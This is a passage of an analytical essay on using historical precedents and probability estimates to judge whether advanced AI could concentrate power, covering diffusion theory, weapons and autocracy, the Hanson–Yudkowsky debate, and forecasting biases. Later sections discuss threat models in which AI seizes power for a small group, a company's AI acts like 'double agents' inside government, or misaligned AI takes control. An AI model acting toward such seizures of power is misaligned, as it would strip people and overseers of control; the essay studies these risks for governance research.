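In Ding's account, Britain overtook its rivals because many industries adopted iron machinery, not because it dominated cotton textiles. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, repair and adapt machines. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. Japan later led in consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry, but it did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

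Three cases cannot rule out other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, and it might have overtaken Britain even with a less impressive machine-tool industry. Ding's theory still usefully predicts that a country with a slightly worse technology and many more competent users should eventually beat the inventor. His emphasis on slow adoption fits the Council's observation that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology investments made in the 1970s and 1980s.

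For AI, the theory implies that a few months' lead in building the best model matters less than how well firms and public agencies use models in general. The theory would be less reliable if AI could handle adoption itself, by redesigning factories and training their staff. It also explains only long-term economic growth, not power gained by hacking or force.

### Modern weapons and dictators

A technology can change who holds power inside a country even if many countries have it. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) studied 29 repressive military technologies in independent countries between 1820 and 2010, and found that they spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did.

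In Western Europe, weapons and civilian industry developed together. Krupp and Vickers, for example, made steel before they made guns. Governments gained new means of repression at about the same pace as their citizens became richer and demanded more rights. Rulers elsewhere could buy the weapons ready-made. Hariri and Wingender note in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that countries centuries behind Western Europe in economic development were often only decades behind in weapons. They call this a coercive imbalance.

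Hariri and Wingender found that among autocracies with similar income per person, those with more advanced weapons than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies. If a poorly armed autocracy had a 2 percent chance of democratising each year, a well-armed one would have a 1 percent chance. Over 20 years, their chances would be about 33 and 18 percent. The start of a resistance movement also made democracy significantly more likely, but only where weapons were not ahead of economic development.

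This comparison could be misleading if rulers bought more weapons because they already feared a revolt. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's arsenal from other countries' weapons, giving nearby countries more weight. A ruler's fear of revolt should have little effect on what other countries buy. The method works only if other countries' weapons affect a country's chances of democracy solely through that country's own weapons.

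In *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) checked the results using the original data, which cover 169 countries. They gave newer weapons more weight than older ones, and they repeated the analysis leaving out one country, decade or region at a time. The main estimates stayed about the same size, though some became less statistically certain.

Hariri and Wingender had found no relation between the predicted arsenals and income, trade or war, any of which might also have affected democracy. In another check, Sen and colleagues shuffled the predictions at random 1,000 times. The real predictions were more strongly related to each of these factors than at least 97 percent of the shuffled ones. The researchers used a shortcut because the full test would have taken about ten days of computing, so the result is a reason for caution but not a refutation.

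The autocrats in this study had a technological lead over their own citizens, which helped them stay in power but did not make their governments more capable. They did not invent the technology and had no lasting lead over other states. In a second study, covering 1850 to 2010, Hariri and Wingender found that coercive imbalances led to more violent repression, fewer censuses and more corrupt bureaucracies. Selectorate theory would predict roughly this for rulers who can survive with few supporters.

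### Railways and mass armies

Some technologies make rulers need more people. Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land, so an army of several million would soon have starved. Trains could supply armies of that size, which gave governments a reason to conscript people from every social class.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this explanation with data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They had 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. They compared armies before and after three dates, allowing for fixed differences between countries:

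| Date | Average change in army size | Average change in share of population mobilised |
|---|---|---|
| 1789, French Revolution | No clear change | No clear change |
| 1859, first major use of railways in war | 2.0 million more soldiers | Up 2.1 percentage points |
| 1970, modern cruise missiles | 1.2 million fewer soldiers | Down 2.0 percentage points |

In the eighteenth century, great powers at war mobilised an average of 1.6 percent of their people, so the change after 1859 more than doubled the rate. The rate did not clearly change after 1789, which is evidence against a popular view that the French Revolution created the mass army by inspiring citizens to fight for the nation. France conscripted rich and poor alike in 1793, but only briefly, and wealthy Frenchmen could pay substitutes to serve for them until 1872.

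Many things changed after 1859, so Onorato and colleagues also looked at the length of each country's railways. Every additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. These estimates would be misleading if governments built railways because they were planning large wars. Onorato and colleagues cite research by Dan Bogart that makes this less likely, because it found that governments facing military threats tended to take over existing railways but did not generally build more track.

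Leaving out the First World War changes these results little, but the two world wars together have a large influence on them. The evidence about cruise missiles is even weaker, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and were acquiring nuclear weapons and other long-range arms in the same period.

Railways gave no great power a lasting monopoly, since all the great powers built them. The longer-lasting change was inside each country, where governments came to depend on millions of ordinary soldiers. Onorato and colleagues cite other research linking mass warfare to more progressive taxes and a smaller share of income for the rich. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. The timing suggests a link, but Onorato and colleagues studied the size of armies and did not test whether mass armies caused democracy.

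Hariri and Wingender argue that since the era of mass armies ended, governments have had less need to offer people political rights in return for fighting. Tanks and aircraft do far more damage per soldier than muskets did, so modern governments can fight with fewer people. On this account, ordinary people gained political power partly because of a temporary stage in military technology.

### The cases compared

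| Case | Who controlled the technology | Size and length of the lead | What the holder tried to do | What it gained | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | US government, with the president deciding on use | Total, but with few bombs; four years | Deter the Soviet Union and negotiate international control | Possibly deterrence, but no domination | American restraint, Soviet spying, the strength of the Soviet army |
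| Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Small Spanish expeditions, later the crown | Large in some weapons but not overwhelming; decades | Conquer empires | Two empires, with full control of Peru taking 40 years | Smallpox, local allies, civil war, diplomatic skill |
| Britain's industrial lead | Thousands of private firms | Large in manufacturing; most of a century | Make profits, while the state tried to limit copying | About 9 percent of world output and a dominant navy | Coal, an existing empire, population growth, a broad base of mechanics |
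| Modern weapons in autocracies, 1820–2010 | Rulers who mostly imported them | Large over their own citizens; often lasting | Stay in power | Half the likelihood of democratisation | Regional influences that affect both weapons and democracy |
| Railways and mass armies, from 1859 | All the great powers | No lasting lead over one another | Raise and supply larger armies | Armies of millions, and greater dependence on citizens | The world wars, population growth, nationalism |

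## How far historical precedent can be extended

Anyone who argues from precedent claims both that something happened and that the new case is similar enough for it to happen again. People who agree on every fact about the atomic bomb can still disagree about whether its history is a guide to AI.

*Meta question here*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, explains that reference classes, or groups of similar past cases, help forecasters because things that look alike often work alike. When people group cases by visible features, they usually also group them by the hidden features that determine what happens. This works best if the group has a simple definition, which a forecaster can't easily adjust to fit a favourite conclusion. But a simple definition can still mislead. In the comment's example, someone could group cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, with religious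 beliefs in an afterlife because both offer a very long life, but whether doctors could ever repair a frozen brain is a question about biology.

### Few cases, famous cases and tangled causes

Major technological transitions are rare, so a consistent record may be luck. If each one had a 30 percent chance of letting a single group dominate, two would pass without domination about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, questions why anyone should treat two transitions in human history as the start of a regular series. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, and that forecasting a transition requires some model. Two cases may be the best evidence available, but they don't justify much confidence.

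Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Kokotajlo found his three conquerors by looking for successful ones, and people easily forget technological leads that came to nothing. The economist Robin Hanson describes one in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of mostly 2008 blog posts. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

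Even a well-documented case may have several causes that acted together. Steel weapons, smallpox and local allies all helped Cortés in Mexico. Nobody can fully separate their effects, because there is no otherwise similar conquest in which any of them was missing.

### The need for people

A precedent can also fail when the new technology removes a condition that the old outcome depended on. In every past case, the people in charge needed many others to work, fight and run the government. Truman needed scientists and bomber crews, British factory owners needed mechanics, and dictators with plenty of weapons needed soldiers willing to use them.

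Every country in history has needed human workers, soldiers and officials. Because there is no country without this need to compare them with, the historical record cannot show whether ordinary people would keep their influence if rulers stopped needing them.

Rulers have needed more people at some times than at others, which gives some evidence about how power shifts when they need fewer. Railways made governments depend on millions of soldiers, while modern weapons let autocrats manage with fewer and made democracy less likely. But no past case includes an army shrinking to no soldiers at all. That last step could matter far more than all the earlier ones, because nobody would be left to refuse an order, whereas an army cut from 100,000 soldiers to 10,000 still has 10,000 people who could mutiny.

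Oil states are the closest precedent for a world of cheap AI labour. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes another writer whose best-case outcome for such a world is a richer, more unequal and unusually static Norway. Norway shows that a democracy can share income that requires little human work. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs soldiers, police and civil servants, so it is a precedent for only part of what AI might change.

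The belief that today's owners of capital will stay in charge after AI arrives also depends on what they own remaining important. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) offers the Industrial Revolution as a counterexample. Before then, capital was mainly farmland worked by tenants, and its owners lost control as industry changed what counted as capital. Some landowners invested in mines and railways, so an analyst who uses this precedent should ask how quickly today's owners could move their wealth into whatever becomes valuable next.

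The Centre for Future Generations thinks historical analogies are of limited use for advanced AI because progress is unusually fast, AI may speed up its own development, and politics is uncertain. This warning is sensible, but it does not show which parts of a precedent an analyst should discard. It is easier to check whether armies and factories still depend on human staff. As long as they do, precedents that rely on this dependence still apply.

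### Hanson's argument from earlier transitions

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated how much we can learn about AI from the distant past. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* contrasts inside-view forecasts, which work from the details of the case at hand, with outside-view forecasts, which use statistics from similar cases. Hanson preferred the outside view because errors build up quickly when people reason about details.

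Hanson used past sudden increases in the rate of growth as precedents, and gives the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, then about every 900 years under farming. Since industrialisation, world output has doubled about every 15 years. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson calculated that if the next transition followed the same pattern, the economy would double every week to every month. However, his ratios give a range of about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

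Hanson also thought that the groups that started each transition had gained less of an advantage over others than those that started the one before. Britain, for example, gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe by industrialising first, although Western Europe gained more relative to everyone else. He suggested three causes:

- **Fewer generations:** each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations, which leaves less time for early adopters to pull ahead.
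- **Shared information:** a new idea can spread by copying, so its inventors no longer have to displace everyone else for it to catch on.
- **Interdependence:** groups that rely on one another find it harder to displace one another.

He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, and nothing like an AI in somebody's basement taking over the world.

### Yudkowsky's reply

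In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky accepts that outside views, which are forecasts based on similar past cases, work well for familiar tasks. He describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they also said one day before the deadline. They would have made a better forecast by using that answer and ignoring their plans.

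Yudkowsky denied that forecasting from past cases works for AI, because people can choose whichever cases suit them, a practice he called "reference class tennis". Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry. Another participant on LessWrong grouped the belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. If he had to choose, Yudkowsky would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which extrapolating from the past would have been far too conservative. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their group was the right one.

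The choice of precedents affects projections of power even if everyone accepts that history is relevant. Hanson selected transitions by how much they increased growth, so his list leaves out European overseas expansion, which would rank near the top of a list of conquests. By 1700, well before industry accelerated the world economy, European states already ruled much of the Americas and dominated ocean trade.

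In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky proposes a rule that we should distrust a trend when its underlying causes are about to change. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the capability of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, though he does not claim to know by how much. He also cannot think of a historical case that could test his rule against simple extrapolation.

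The speed of individual processors rose for decades and then stalled around 2004. Engineers had explained in 1974 that one kind of leakage current would not shrink along with transistors, and the industry warned in its 2001 roadmap that leakage could soon block further progress. People who understood the cause had good reason to doubt that the trend would continue. Yet the speed targets in the same roadmaps were still far too optimistic, so knowing the cause was not enough to predict exactly when the trend would end.

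Hanson denied that he was relying on superficial likenesses. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that the question determines which similarities matter. A hammer's texture and colour matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall, but not to someone deciding how hard it would be to carry. For questions about innovation, he trusted concepts that economists had tested on many cases more than Yudkowsky's newer and less tested theory.

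Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory that the most powerful changes improve the process that produces other improvements, as sex did for evolution and science did for human thought. He took the theory to predict that writing and science would have sped up the growth of human populations and economies the most. But writing seems to have followed farming, and he thought networks of specialists mattered more to industry than scientific thinking did. Yudkowsky answered that he was describing how fast useful designs improve, not how fast populations or economies grow. His answer may be correct, but it makes his theory harder to check against history.

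### What survives of the dispute

Two of Hanson's three causes are still reasons to expect gains to spread, but only under certain conditions. Information about AI does leak, and open-weight models have caught up with the best publicly available models within months. A reader of Hanson's post objected that a company could keep its AI on its own servers, where nobody could take it apart. Rivals have imitated such systems anyway, though they might not keep up during an intelligence explosion. Interdependence also protects others as long as the leader needs foreign chip-making machines and customers.

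The argument about generations could reverse if AI generations were much shorter than human ones. Assuming a human generation lasts 25 years, the economy took about 10,000 generations to double among hunter-gatherers, 36 among farmers and less than one in the industrial era. If AI systems could produce an improved generation every day, a one-month doubling would contain 30 generations, almost as many as in the farming era. Hanson noted that this cause was sensitive to changes in the length of a generation.

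Hanson extends some historical patterns but not others. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he observes that machines have so far usually raised the incomes of more workers than they displaced, but he expects human labour to stop earning most income if machines can do nearly every job. His prediction of moderate inequality therefore applies to differences between early and late adopters of a technology, and workers who own no machines can take little reassurance from it.

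Hanson was also less certain than his argument might suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his pattern of growth did not continue, Hanson gave that outcome a probability of a quarter to a half. He also listed 15 factors that affect the size of a winner's advantage, and Yudkowsky agreed with all of them. For example, the advantage grows if past wins make future ones easier or if the winner can seize valuable resources with little effort, and it shrinks if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. Yudkowsky added a few more factors, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this one explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

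Later events favour neither side clearly. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, an estimate that now looks much too long. So far, he has been right that several competitors would stay close together. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope that a machine would think because, like the brain, it was a neural network. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, and a later reader remarked that the passage had aged poorly. Neither long-run statistics nor reasoning about causes was reliable enough to use alone.

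### Analogies in the Vietnam decisions

Governments have relied partly on poor analogies when making harmful decisions. In his 1992 book *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. He used declassified documents and interviews to find out whether historical comparisons had shaped the officials' thinking or only helped them defend their choices in public.

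Khong concluded that the comparisons had a real influence, especially the one with the Korean War. Korea suggested that the United States could stop a communist attack by force, but also that pushing too hard could bring in China, as it had in 1950. This helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual escalation over withdrawal or a much heavier attack. Korea was also easy to remember, especially for Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, who had been responsible for East Asian affairs at the State Department when that war began.

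George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred a comparison with France, which had lost its war in Vietnam after the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He also pointed out that South Korea had had a stable government and United Nations support, and had faced an open invasion across a border, whereas South Vietnam had an unstable government and was fighting guerrillas, many of them local.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, responded to the French comparison by listing differences, such as that France had been a colonial power and that its war had been unpopular at home. Much of this was true, but it did not answer Ball's main worry that a foreign army might be unable to defeat guerrillas in the jungle if the population would not cooperate. Khong found that officials tended to choose analogies for superficial reasons and to keep using them after colleagues had pointed out their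 flaws. Ball's comparison turned out much better, though one successful analogy does not prove that he was good at choosing them.

In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, advised decision-makers to first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They should do this before listing how the present resembles and differs from any past case that comes to mind.

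One example is the swine flu scare of 1976. Scientists thought a virus found at an American army base was related to the one behind the deadly pandemic of 1918, and the government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. But there were important differences from 1918. Doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu, and nobody had found the virus spreading outside the base. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign after vaccinating about 40 million people, partly because of reports of a rare paralysing illness among them.

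During the planning, Russell Alexander, a public health expert, asked what new evidence would make the government change course. Neustadt and May recommend asking this about any important presumption. Bundy's response to Ball shows why listing differences may not be enough. Any two events differ in countless ways, so people who dislike a comparison can always find some difference, but it matters only if it affects what caused the earlier outcome.

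### A procedure for transferring a precedent

An analyst can combine these lessons into four steps:

1. State the mechanism that produced the outcome in the old case. If historians disagree about it, write down each plausible mechanism.
2. List what each mechanism needed in order to work. Do this before looking at the new case, so that a preferred conclusion does not influence the list.
3. Check whether each requirement holds in the new case, and for how long.
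4. Keep only the part of the conclusion whose requirements still hold.

Hanson's 15 factors are a useful starting point for the second step when the claim is about how widely the gains from a technology will spread. It also helps to ask someone who doubts the conclusion to do the third step.

### Applying it to the nuclear monopoly

Consider the argument that the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly, so an AI leader would not dominate. The case does refute the claim that a monopoly on a powerful weapon always brings domination, since one exception is enough for that. To support the claim that an AI leader would not dominate, the reasons the United States held back or gained little would have to apply to AI as well:

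| Reason in 1945–49 | Does it apply to an AI leader? |
|---|---|
| The country had few bombs and bombers | Partly. Software is quick to copy if there is enough computing power, but missiles and drones still need factories |
| Bombs could destroy a city but not govern it | Less as AI becomes able to police and administer |
| The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe | Yes, and rivals such as China and Russia now also have nuclear weapons |
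| Truman and his advisers did not want to start a war | Only if the controller has similar aims or faces similar checks |
| Officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did | Probably not. AI developers can see that rivals are close behind |
| Using the monopoly meant threatening or fighting a war | Not always. A leader might try to outgrow its rivals peacefully |
| Many people had to cooperate in an attack | Yes, until machines can do their work |

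The precedent supports only the much narrower claim that a government under its normal checks, with a short lead and an army that still needs people, would probably not attack a nuclear-armed rival. It is a poor guide to what a dictator, a company or an AI system would do. It also offers little evidence about power at home, because Truman could not have used atomic bombs to win an election or replace the civil service, whereas a president might use AI for both.

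Even the narrower claim could stop being true. If a country's weapons factories and armed forces began to run without human staff, the last row would no longer apply, and the first would depend on how fast the automated factories could produce weapons. Reliable defences against nuclear missiles would weaken the third. Expecting a short lead could even make a leader in AI more willing than Truman was to act early, so this difference weakens the reassuring conclusion.

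The same procedure applies to alarming precedents. Cortés conquered Mexico with 500 men, but this is weak evidence that a small group with advanced AI could conquer a modern state. He relied on local allies, so his success required resentful groups with their own armies, as well as rulers who did not understand the newcomers. Modern states have many resentful citizens, and an AI system could contact millions of them at once, but few have an army. Governments also already watch AI companies, and most have rules for replacing a captured leader. The precedent is therefore more relevant to a country in civil war, where a small group with better AI could join one side and gain influence over it.

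## Assigning probabilities without misleading yourself

Projections and precedents can show that an outcome is possible and what it would require, but not how likely it is. Anyone deciding how much effort to put into preventing it needs at least a rough estimate of its probability. Analysts usually make this estimate by breaking the scenario into steps, judging the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results.

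### Multiplying the steps

The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

In a summary of their work on coups, Davidson and colleagues describe a chain of three events: humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for that group. Suppose an analyst gives the first event a 70 percent chance, the second a 20 percent chance if the first happens, and the third a 30 percent chance if the first two happen. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 4 percent.

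People easily forget that each probability in the chain assumes the earlier steps have happened. Someone asked how likely AI is to seize power for a small group might answer 5 percent, because in most futures no small group controls the AI. Using that 5 percent as the last number in the chain would give a total of 0.7 percent, which is too low because it counts the improbability of the earlier steps twice.

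A long chain of events is less likely than it seems. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance, given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is only 11 percent. But a sceptic can make almost any outcome look impossible by adding steps it does not need. A chief executive's coup might begin with a stolen password, but it could also begin in many other ways, so an estimate of how likely such a coup is should not count the theft as a required step.

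Multiplying gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. If there are several routes, the analyst has to add up their probabilities without counting any future twice. This is difficult for power concentration because the routes can combine. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told 80,000 Hours that she worries most about mixtures of open power grabs, extreme wealth, and damage to the public's ability to understand what is happening. If a power grab and a gradual build-up of wealth each have a 10 percent chance of concentrating power, and both do so in 5 percent of futures, the chance that at least one does is 15 percent, not the 20 percent that simple addition gives.

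### Forethought's 23 percent

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by an author who posts online as nonplus, gives a set of such estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

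A reader who doubts either assumption has to multiply the estimate by the probability that the assumption holds. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 percent chance of being solved if it does, would get 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 7 percent. That figure leaves out futures in which a small group takes control using less capable AI, and futures in which misaligned AI takes control and people have none.

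More than half of the 23 percent comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. In the two largest, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8 percent. The main reason nonplus gives is that the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and act against it. The export controls of June 2026 give this reason some support, since the US government got two of Anthropic's models switched off within three days of their release, although Anthropic cooperated. The reason does not apply to a company leader working with the head of government.

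Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, is more worried about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that once AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could leave the police and the army dependent on one company's AI for defense against other AI systems, including that company's own. If the company had trained its AI to obey the chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

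Cotra stresses that all this depends on how fast AI improves. One reader replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. Different assumptions about speed probably explain much of the difference between her concern and the 8 percent, so anyone who expects decisive progress to take weeks should probably assign a higher probability.

The 8 percent is the chance that a company leader gains control of the technology and that extreme concentration follows, so it also does not mean that company control is fairly safe. If company leaders gained control in only 10 percent of futures, extreme concentration would follow in four out of five of those futures. If they gained control in 80 percent, it would follow in one in ten.

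All these numbers rest heavily on personal judgement. nonplus gives wide ranges and explains that they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep the estimates consistent with one another, but it does not add evidence. Small changes in judgement can have large effects. Four steps with a 70 percent chance each have a combined chance of 24 percent, but this falls to 13 percent if each step has a 60 percent chance and rises to 41 percent if each has an 80 percent chance. Few people can say with confidence whether a step that has never happened has a 60 or an 80 percent chance.

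The estimates are more useful for locating disagreements. Two people who get 5 and 40 percent can compare their steps and may find they disagree about only one, such as whether an army would obey an illegal order. nonplus ends with a list of questions whose answers would most change the estimates. That list may help other researchers more than the 23 percent estimate.

### Learning who has control and choosing who has it

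An analyst might find that power concentration is more common in futures where a company controls the technology than in futures where a government does. Something else could cause both company control and concentration, so having governments take over the companies might not make concentration less likely.

Speed could do this. Fast change makes company control more likely because the government has little time to step in, and it makes concentration more likely because rivals and institutions have little time to respond. The following example uses invented numbers. Fast change has a probability of 0.3. A company controls the technology in 60 percent of fast cases and 20 percent of slow ones, and otherwise a government does. Power concentration follows in 50 percent of fast cases and 5 percent of slow ones, whoever is in control. In 1,000 possible futures:

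| | Futures | Futures with concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change, company in control | 180 | 90 |
| Fast change, government in control | 120 | 60 |
| Slow change, company in control | 140 | 7 |
| Slow change, government in control | 560 | 28 |

A company is in control in 320 of these futures, and 97 of those (30 percent) end in concentration. A government is in control in 680, and 88 of those (13 percent) end in concentration. The controller makes no difference to the outcome in this example. Company control looks more than twice as dangerous because 56 percent of the futures with company control are fast, compared with 18 percent of those with government control.

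Now suppose that a law puts a government in control in every future and changes nothing else. Speed stays the same, so the probability of concentration is

(0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.185

or 18.5 percent. A law that put a company in control every time would give exactly the same result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference by writing "do(company)" when somebody sets the controller and plain "company" when somebody only observes it.

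Both kinds of number are useful. An investor or a foreign government that learns a company has gained control should raise its estimate of concentration from 18.5 to 30 percent, because the news is evidence that change is fast. A legislator deciding whether to nationalise the company should ignore the 30 percent and estimate how much nationalisation would change the probability of concentration.

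The comparison can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose that in fast cases concentration follows in 40 percent of futures with company control and 60 percent of those with government control, and that everything else stays the same. Company control is now safer, but concentration still follows in about 25 percent of all futures with company control and only 15 percent of those with government control, because more of the futures with company control are fast. If the legislator always put a government in control, the overall chance of concentration would be 21.5 percent, compared with 15.5 percent if the legislator always chose a company.

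To avoid this mistake, the analyst can compare controllers separately within fast and slow futures, then weight the results by how likely each speed is. For the same reason, it helps to compare scenarios with the same lead and diffusion but different controllers. The method works only if the analyst has thought of all the important common causes. For example, a weak or corrupt state might fail both to take over a company and to stop anyone from abusing their power, whatever the speed.

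Changing who controls AI can also change how fast it develops. If nationalisation drove away researchers and cut the chance of fast change from 30 to 15 percent, the probability of concentration in the original example would fall from 18.5 to about 12 percent. In that case nationalisation would reduce the danger only by slowing AI down, so a legislator could get the same benefit from any other measure that slowed it equally.

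Cotra proposes policies that leave companies in control. One would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, and another would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. To judge these policies, an analyst has to estimate how much they would lower the probability that power becomes concentrated when a company is in control and change is fast, which is the 50 percent in the example. The analyst could not learn this by comparing companies with governments.

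### How detailed stories distort judgement

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Yet people often rate the more detailed scenario as more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at an international conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers) was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high.

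Students made similar mistakes. On average, they gave a 2.2 percent chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but 3.1 percent to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe. This is a serious problem for projections of power, which consist largely of plausible causal stories. The story that a president worried about losing an election orders loyal AI to seize the ballot boxes may sound likelier than the claim that a president seizes them, even though the second claim also covers seizures with any other motive.

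Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the result. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that the others had not considered, in which case their higher estimate was reasonable and the other group had lacked imagination. But this cannot explain errors by people who saw both options at once. In another experiment, students chose which sequence of colours to bet on in 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra roll added at the beginning, so it could never win unless the shorter one did. Among 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence.

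Tversky and Kahneman found that people were much less likely to judge a subset larger than the whole group when asked for counts instead of percentages. When asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of students gave the second group a higher figure. When asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did, and this fell to 11 percent when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. An analyst can likewise ask how many of 1,000 futures contain a company in control, and then how many of those end in concentration of power.

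Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's overall record were no different. Students who also had to explain the imagined result gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it, so Carroll concluded that the outcome seemed more likely because it had become easier to bring to mind.

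The lack of an effect on the season's record is a reason not to exaggerate this danger. But these students imagined an outcome only briefly, whereas people who write scenarios may spend months on one. Someone who has just written a vivid ending in which a company takes over is poorly placed to judge how likely it is. It would be better to estimate the probability before starting to write, or to ask somebody who has not read the story.

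Splitting an outcome into many versions causes a different problem. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions, asked some of them whether Quebec would leave Canada. As Collins recounts in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1.0, as they should. When Tetlock then asked about many specific combinations of election results, referendum results, economic trouble and ill feeling, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

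The exercise hurt the better forecasters most. Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes usually predict better, but their probabilities in this exercise added up to 2.09. When they adjusted the numbers to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

Rescaling probabilities so that they total 100 percent may not correct the error. Suppose an expert first gives a united Canada 90 percent and a break-up 10 percent. After reading about four ways Canada could break up, the expert gives each of them 15 percent and still gives a united Canada 90 percent, for a total of 150 percent. Dividing everything by 1.5 corrects the total, but the probability of a break-up is now 40 percent, four times the original estimate. Someone who writes six scenarios in which power concentrates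 and one in which it spreads may overestimate concentration for the same reason.

Scenarios do not always make forecasts worse. In a later forecasting tournament, some participants learned to develop scenarios and others learned to reason about probabilities. The training took less than an hour a year, but Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls it a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. The scenario training taught people to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent. However, most of the tournament's questions were about events less than a year away, so the training might help less with projecting who will hold power in ten years.

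### The case for detail

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky argues that every detail in a forecast needs its own support. If somebody predicts an arms race that begins with China, the listener should ask how they know it will be China. This is good advice for judging how likely a particular story is. But forecasters who took it as a reason not to write detailed stories would lose the main advantage of those stories, which is that they reveal gaps in an argument.

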